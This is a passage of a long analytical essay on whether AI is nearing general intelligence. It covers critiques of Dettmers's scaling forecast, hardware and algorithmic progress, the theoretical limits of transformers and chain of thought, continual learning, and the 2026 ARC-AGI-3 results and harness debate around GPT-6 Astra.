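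Dettmers could reply that Tensor Cores and lower precision produced much of the gain in arithmetic, and that such features run out. But his chronology doesn't support a break in 2018. Del Sozzo and colleagues record that Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory to these chips in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. Three of his six later features therefore date from when he thinks GPUs were still improving normally. One-off features have been a normal source of progress for a decade, and engineers may find more even though each one runs out.

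But Del Sozzo and colleagues partly agree with Dettmers about precision. They criticize "Huang's law", a popular account of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also think it implausible that designers can keep reducing the number of bits.

Nine months after his essay, Dettmers himself went well below 4 bits. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) reported high-quality output from a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per weight, running at 450 tokens a second on Apple's chips. An AI agent had optimized the kernels for those chips after a single command. At 1.5 bits, the weights of a 125-billion-parameter model take up about 23 gigabytes, and his framework runs a model of that size on an ordinary desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

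He had predicted that using fewer than 4 bits would save memory but make computation less efficient. That may still be true, since a chip has to convert such weights to a wider format before it can use them. But when a model writes for a single user, the arithmetic circuits have spare capacity, so the trade-off is well worth making. By his own reasoning, improvements in memory matter most, and in the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, 1.5-bit weights would cut the time needed to read them from memory from 21 milliseconds to 4.

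Newer hardware has also eased the bottleneck directly. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of about 22 terabytes a second for its Rubin chip, planned for 2026, compared with 8 for Blackwell. Dettmers had allowed for better memory but thought little else would be left to improve.

### A year of progress, often with modest training runs

In December 2025 Dettmers also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had accelerated up to that point. The best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The change came around April 2024, about when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before they answer. Progress did not level off in 2026 either, when AI systems proved the Unique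 Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

The supply of computing kept growing too, but more slowly than before. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, a 90-fold increase takes about five years. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI examined how much capacity all the chips sold so far had for running AI agents. It attributed the growth largely to newer chips, though it expected the pace to slow. Newer chips could not have made such a difference if GPUs had stopped improving in any way that matters.

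Single sites have also become very large. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. That would power nearly 700,000 H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts each that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Even at Fu's 20 per cent utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days.

Many leading models needed less than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders had usually overestimated the figures, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had estimated that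 better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. If that gain carried over to the Chinchilla formula, it would equal a 90-fold increase in compute after two and a half years, without any new chips.

The most serious problem for the forecast is its fourth step, the claim that software can improve little further. Without that claim, Dettmers can't conclude that progress will end because scaling is expensive. His argument for it is mostly about the transformer, and he may be right that its design is hard to beat. But developers have also improved the training data, the reinforcement learning and the way models use computing time when they answer, and none of these improvements requires a better transformer.

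Hardware still matters even as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that they could explain came from changes that help more at larger scale. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Dettmers deserves credit for a related warning that hardware would become a liability if research and software improved models more than scale did, because smaller companies could then catch up cheaply. One OpenAI model fits this account, because its size alone did not make it worth its running costs. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) recalls that Altman described the enormous model as "magic" when it was new in February 2025, but OpenAI announced its withdrawal two months later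 and shut it down in July. The broader prediction has not come true so far, because companies have found so many uses for their chips that they remain short of them.

His deadline for scaling, two years after the essay, is December 2027 and has not passed. The gains from connecting chips better may last until then or longer. Developers could still hit a limit on the size of training runs, but that would not necessarily stop them, since they have made rapid progress with runs well below what the largest data centres could handle.

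### What researchers thought of scaling in 2025

Many AI researchers shared Dettmers's doubts about scaling, though often for other reasons. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of these, 76 per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

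The result supports Dettmers less than it seems to, because the question doesn't specify what counts as a current approach. A respondent who expected AGI from larger models combined with reinforcement learning, search or lasting memory could have given either answer. Someone could also expect chips to improve for decades and still choose "very unlikely" because they think language models lack some essential ability. The survey does show that in early 2025 most of these researchers thought more computing would not be enough by itself. Progress over the following year is consistent with this view, since much of it came from better methods.

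### An AGI that can do physical work

Dettmers argues that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those for language models, but that their data is far more expensive. A developer can copy text from the internet, but a robot has to collect its data in the physical world, whose details are very complicated. He adds that specialized machines already run some factories without people, and that most of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. For example, no robot can reliably stitch sleeves to a T-shirt, but he sees little money in automating that task. He also doubts that he needs a robot to unload a dishwasher when he can do it in two minutes.

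The point about data is good, and it could delay capable robots for a long time. But whether a robot is worth buying is separate from whether anyone can build it. The economic point also fits poorly with his definition, which includes physical tasks because they make up so much of the economy. Nursing, building, cleaning and repair employ many people in places not set up for machines, and a robot that could do such jobs would be worth a lot of money.

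Robots have improved since the essay, but none can yet do all the physical work that people do. It is too early to say whether the cost of data will prevent this. Even if it does, that would rule out only AGI as Dettmers defines it, which includes physical work. A machine without a robot body could still reach the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

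## The transformer: what its architecture can compute and learn

If Dettmers is right that the transformer is hard to beat, its limits will matter for a long time. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all current language models use some version of it. A transformer performs the same fixed number of steps for every token it writes, however hard the problem is. Theorists have worked out much of what this prevents it from computing, and those limits change greatly once the model can write down intermediate results. The model's weights also stay the same while people use it, so it doesn't learn from its work as a new employee would.

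### From text to the next token

The model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, has 28 layers, and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B has 64.

Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. From every vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position up to that point, which gives a score sⱼ for every position j. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

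weight of position j = e^(sⱼ) / Σ(k) e^(sₖ)

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 79, 11 and 11 per cent. The layer adds up the values using these weights and combines the result with the old vector. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token, adds the token to the text and starts again.

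A transformer layer can process all positions of a text at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. But each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If layer 20 computes a result, layer 5 can't use it at any position until the model has output it as a token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the model outputs the next token, however long the text is.

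### Wide but shallow circuits

Theorists describe this limit with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates can be NOT, AND, OR or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate except NOT can have any number of inputs. Despite their fixed depth, these circuits can multiply, divide and sort.

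*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about which problems transformers can solve. A transformer without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit, using MAJORITY gates for the averages that attention computes. Since the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is too.

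Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0, though few theorists believe that TC0 contains all of P. Another conjecture is that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates each have only a few inputs and whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. This was still open in November 2026, according to *Applicative theories can count* (2026).

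### Five cups

Suppose five cups in a row hide the objects A, B, C, D and E. Someone repeatedly swaps two cups, and the model has to work out the final order of the objects. If the person swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, the order changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, ECADB and finally ECDAB.

Following the swaps one at a time takes one serial step per swap, so a long series needs more steps than the model has layers. A quicker method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, which reduces 1,024 swaps to 512 rearrangements, then 256, and finally to one after ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can solve it for every length in a single pass. The four-cup problem is in TC0.

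The number of rounds grows so slowly that the theorem hardly matters for inputs of realistic size. If each layer could complete one round, 28 layers could handle about 270 million swaps. Real models fail with far fewer swaps when they have to answer immediately, so TC0 alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

The task becomes easy if the model writes down the new order after every swap. Each step then requires only the latest order and the next swap, both of which are in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta give results for different lengths of chain of thought, where n is the length of the input:

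| Tokens of chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a program can do in linear time, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

To imitate a Turing machine, the model records what the machine writes at each step and which way its head moves. It adds up the past movements to find where the head is now, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. Some of these proofs assume an idealized form of attention, but a 2026 proof of the last result uses ordinary softmax attention. A real model can't run forever because its context, the amount of text it can process at once, is finite, but every real computer has finite memory too.

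### What training finds

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on learning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. With a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of representing positions, we can expect a model that has learned from short examples to solve longer ones only if the problem is in TC0, even if the model writes a chain of thought. For other problems, failures keep recurring as the training examples get longer. The proof assumes an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all the short examples.

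One difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. For example, after 699 swaps, the model has to find the 700th in a list where the same few swaps keep recurring. Kraus and colleagues solved this by giving every item its own label. Another difficulty is finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. They solved this by recording each change with the old and new values, such as "A to B", so the model can count how often each value came and went instead of finding the latest entry. They proved that with an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. A real model needs only enough labels for its context.

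The tests used small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 items. On the five-object task, labels alone let the models handle sequences 1.7 times as long, and also recording changes improved the results further. Numbering the items in prompts also helped three existing language models. The limit therefore depends heavily on the format of the training examples, which engineers can change without altering the architecture.

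*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track such rearrangements. The trained model could handle only problems up to a fixed multiple of its training length. Training it further on its own solutions doubled the length at each stage, so seven stages would take it from 8 steps to 1,024. Kraus and colleagues point out that this proof also uses a vocabulary that grows with the problem, so it doesn't contradict theirs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate, in general, what length of training example is sufficient for transformers with two or more layers, so engineers still have to find it by testing.

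In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) uses the ceiling on what transformers can compute to argue that a pure transformer can't learn the structure of language from data. Sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can be nested to any depth, and working out whether they are true is as hard as anything in NC1. The argument assumes that the model must handle unlimited depth. Wei notes that people struggle with just three levels of some kinds of nesting, so a machine at the median human level wouldn't need to handle unlimited depth.

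### When writing out the steps helps

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much chain of thought matters on common tests. Three open models from 2024 answered each question twice, once when they had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, and once when they could reason for up to 2,048. There were 800 questions from each test except HumanEval, which has 164. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models could reason first.

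| Test | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The gain from reasoning was largest on problems with many steps. On one-step GSM8K problems, Qwen 32B scored 54 per cent with direct answers and 98 per cent with reasoning. On problems with seven or more steps, it scored 7 and 93 per cent, though there were only 14 of these. Memorized answers don't explain the difference, because it remained just as large when the names and numbers in the problems changed.

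Kurtulush had also predicted that reasoning would hurt on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, but it didn't. Reasoning clearly harmed only the smallest model's programs, and Kurtulush has no explanation for this. The experiment can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from the benefit of more computation, since a transformer gets both by writing more tokens. The experiment also doesn't confirm the theorem that inspired it, which guarantees failure only for prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens.

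### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, also break down once problems become hard enough. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. On small puzzles, models without chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. Near the size at which they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

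Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A tower of N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and the models could not fit them all in their output. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, they wrote a correct one. The river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three also had no solution, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but its point about the river crossings was correct.

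The output limit explains only some of the failures with the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 discs fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, but the models failed on smaller towers. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test in July 2025 and asked for only a few moves at a time. The models still failed at around eight discs, which take 255 moves, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

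The Apple experiments showed that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long mechanical procedure. But most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without a board in front of them, and would prefer to use a program. The failures are therefore poor evidence that the models' reasoning was an illusion, and they don't show a fixed limit of the transformer.

### Do errors compound?

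Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued from 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, the chance that the answer is still correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 tokens.

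The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model can correct its mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong in 1 per cent of steps and has a 20 per cent chance of correcting a mistake at each later step. The probability that the answer contains an uncorrected mistake then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 per cent, however long the answer is.

Language models were unreliable at correcting their own mistakes when LeCun made the argument. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models asked to review their answers often changed right ones to wrong ones. Reasoning models are much better at correcting themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) learned to stop and recheck its work through training that rewarded only correct final answers and the right format.

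Outside checks help even more. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 4 in 100 million. Lean rejects faulty steps, so the system that wrote the proof could retry each one until it was right. LeCun's formula is still a reason for caution about long tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake until the end.

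### Frozen weights and finite context

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argued that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, partly because an AGI would need long-term memory to avoid repeating its mistakes. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II but could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Language models are far more flexible because they can learn from instructions and examples in their context. But this learning doesn't change their weights, and as *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out, it is lost when the conversation ends.

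A model can learn new things through further training, but this tends to damage its old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, all equal to 1. Its answer to question A is the sum of the first two weights, which gives the correct answer, 2. Its answer to question B is the sum of the last two, which should be 4. Training on B alone raises the last two weights to 2 each, which corrects the answer to B but changes the answer to A to 3. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would answer both questions correctly, and training on both together finds weights that work. A large model has billions of shared weights and far too much old knowledge to train on all of it again each time it learns something new.

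*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes two common workarounds for models forgetting old knowledge when they learn new facts. Developers mix old training data with the new, or they freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Continual Learning* (2025) names more recent attempts by Google and Meta. Meta's method stores knowledge in many small memory slots and changes only those that matter most for the new text. In Meta's tests, learning new facts cut the model's score on older questions by 89 per cent with ordinary training, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with the new method.

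Another approach is to keep the memory outside the weights. A retrieval system searches a store of documents and puts relevant passages into the context, and many AI agents write notes in files to reread later. This takes little compute, people can inspect the memory, and nothing in the weights gets lost. It works well for facts, preferences and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The notes also take up limited space in the context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write better notes by rewarding them for their results on later tasks and penalizing long notes, but its author had not yet tested the idea.

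*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines both approaches. The model's context changes quickly in response to written feedback, while its weights change slowly. The method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning of the weights alone required, and the model forgot less and adapted better to the next task. As of 2026, continual learning has several partial solutions, but none lets a model learn on the job for years as people do.

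### Can an imitator become a learner?

Byrnes, who made one of the low estimates of the brain's computing power, thinks the obstacle is deeper. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a hypothetical transformer that learns to imitate another program while that program learns a video game over a million steps. The other program improves by changing its weights, but the transformer's weights are frozen after training, so its layers would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes. A commenter specified that in a single pass, a transformer can imitate only about as many learning steps as it has layers.

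Byrnes argues that notes don't solve the problem. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through all these ideas again for every token, with a fixed number of layers. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks, whereas a student can understand hers because her brain has changed as she studied.

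Commenters replied that a chain of thought removes the limit on serial steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and build on it later. The stored keys and values for that explanation would then have much the same effect as changed weights. The commenters added that reinforcement learning could reward useful notes, and that today's models have had plenty of it, so they are not pure imitators. Byrnes answered that a better explanation is just a better textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never been exposed to linear algebra.

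The theory doesn't settle this. Byrnes accepts that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can imitate any learning program, so his claim is about what is realistic. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In March 2026 he could still say that mathematicians saw no useful new concepts from language models, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October used a construction that Moshkovitz called completely new. This is some evidence against his claim, though one new construction is much less than a new field of mathematics.

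His argument also covers only models whose weights stay frozen. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He also believes that language models working on their own could never invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but his essay doesn't argue for that. Engineers could therefore accept the essay's argument and still try to build a continual learner around a transformer. They may not need one for every purpose, since much useful work requires no new concepts.

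### Loops and recurrence

Other designs change the architecture. A looped transformer sends its output back through the same layers many times before it writes anything, so it can take more serial steps without more weights. Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that such loops can be far more efficient than written steps when much of the work can happen in parallel. A looped model could combine 1,024 swaps of the cups in about ten rounds, while a model that tracks them in writing needs 1,024 steps. In the proof, the model can become wider as the problem grows.

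Looping repeats the calculation for the whole text, but Xu and Sato argue that it needn't be slower per step, because a chip generating one token at a time mostly waits for data. Chain of thought has the advantage that it can make random choices along the way, which lets it estimate the number of solutions to some problems where counting them exactly is too hard. People can also read a chain of thought, whereas looping leaves no text to check.

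Looped models work in practice, at least on a small scale. In October 2025, researchers at ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests.

Recurrent networks, which were standard for language before the transformer, update a state after every token, so their serial steps increase with the length of the text. They are also slow to train, because each update depends on the one before. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba avoid this delay by using simpler updates. But William Merrill and colleagues proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar designs are also confined to TC0, so they have no advantage on the five cups. Several developers now combine recurrent layers with attention. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), three quarters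 of the layers are recurrent, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

Richer recurrence might also answer Byrnes's objection. If the first layer received what the last layer had computed for the previous token, the frozen weights would only need to contain a learning method, and the state could hold what the model had learned. A commenter on his essay accepted that such a design could learn over long periods in principle, but nobody yet knows how best to train it.

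## GPT-6 Astra: testing the claim that general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026, two of the best-known executives in AI suggested that AGI had arrived, despite the transformer's known limits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI began, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

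Brockman was vaguer elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he thought that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross "most people's AGI threshold". When a journalist at the briefing asked whether he was making a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

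Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre for them. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted a week after the launch. So we have to measure Astra against standards other people have proposed.

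### Puzzles that nobody can study for

OpenAI's most widely quoted result came from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. A task in the first version shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An easy rule might be to fill every enclosed hole with yellow, and a harder one to slide each shape until it touches the wall of its own colour.

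Each task has its own rule, and working out the rules takes only ideas that nearly everyone picks up in early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Factual knowledge therefore helps very little, and developers can't store the answers to the private tasks in advance, as they could with Chollet's lookup table for a video game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks and between them solved every one.

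ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Then o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, so the format was familiar, but the rules in the private tasks were still new.

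The second version, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had between two and ten ordinary people try each task, and at least two solved it. A typical person might therefore fail many of the tasks. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition, which limits computing power and bans internet access, scored 24 per cent. A year later the winner scored 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Large commercial models had already reached that level, with GPT-5.6 scoring 92.5 per cent in July.

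In that competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the test's second version. It has far less breadth than a large language model. A specialist can therefore do a good part of the test, so a high score alone doesn't establish that a system is general.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each control does, guess what counts as winning, and plan a way to get there. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. The test measures how efficiently a player learns, so trying everything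 at random is a poor strategy even if it eventually works.

At first, the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Less than six months after the test came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and, between moves, keeps only the notes that the model writes. The higher score came from the "Provider Adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table compares Astra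 with other models, using Faisal's figures and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
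| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra's notes show that it invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was a plan to lengthen one coloured mechanism and shorten another, and "rotate=(49,18)" recorded the location of a button. In a separate setup that let it run its own code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze. It then added rules for fighting guards, modelled their patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened.

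With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn something unfamiliar as quickly as people do, at least as Chollet defines learning. But under his definition, experience includes what the player learned beforehand as well as its actions within the game, and Astra had far more training data than any person could read. Astra is also expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, which would be $188 a game even if spread over a hundred games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Nor does Astra get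 better at inventing shorthands with practice. Huxiu notes that it discards each one after use, which is the continual learning problem again.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the games, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a job or a conversation. Each version of the test is built around something that people find easy and machines can't do, so a high score shows only that machines have closed that particular gap. The fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test the ability to invent new ideas.

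### Is the harness part of the system?

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores started an argument about what the test had measured. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including The Next Web's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score in the standard harness, 62.7 per cent. Astra also scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

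OpenAI had argued the opposite case in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense old context. According to The Decoder, the official harness had discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from what was left. ARC Prize answered that it needed one standard setup, without any company's special features, to compare models fairly.

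Both are right, because they are answering different questions. Giving every model the same minimal equipment makes sense for finding out whose is better, but to find out whether anyone has built a generally intelligent system, it makes sense to test the system people would actually use. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only notes to go on would also play badly. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking, so in this respect the adapter is closer to their conditions.

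The harness does not fully explain the higher score either. The same two features only tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra itself must have contributed a good deal. However, Claude Opus 5, an older model that had scored 30.2 per cent, completed every level with a different harness that Nvidia built. Some of the ability that seemed new in Astra may have been present in earlier models that lacked a good way to use it.

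A harness is more of a problem when its designers build their own understanding of the test into it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, with an open model running for nine hours on a single graphics card. The entry tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after its context fills up. Frieder found that the score came from many good design and training choices, not a single trick. The people who made those choices knew roughly what the games were like, so the score partly measures their intelligence.

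ARC Prize describes a similar case, an earlier entry by Tufa Labs in which a small open model treats every game as a coding problem. The software turns the state of the game into variables, and the model writes and runs Python to examine them. This works well for games on a grid but would need redesigning for many other kinds of task.

Chollet's definition suggests that anything designers add for a particular test counts as prior knowledge, while anything the system uses for all its tasks is part of the system. The adapter is part of the system, since any developer can switch on the same features for any job. The 99.9 per cent is therefore a fair score for Astra as an assembled system. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and even GPT-6.2 does not yet meet that standard.

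### Can Astra do most paid work?

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company's GDPval test comes fairly close to measuring this by comparing a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. But OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

The results OpenAI did publish are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. It found Astra better at long knowledge work but worse at banking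 support and at reasoning about long documents.

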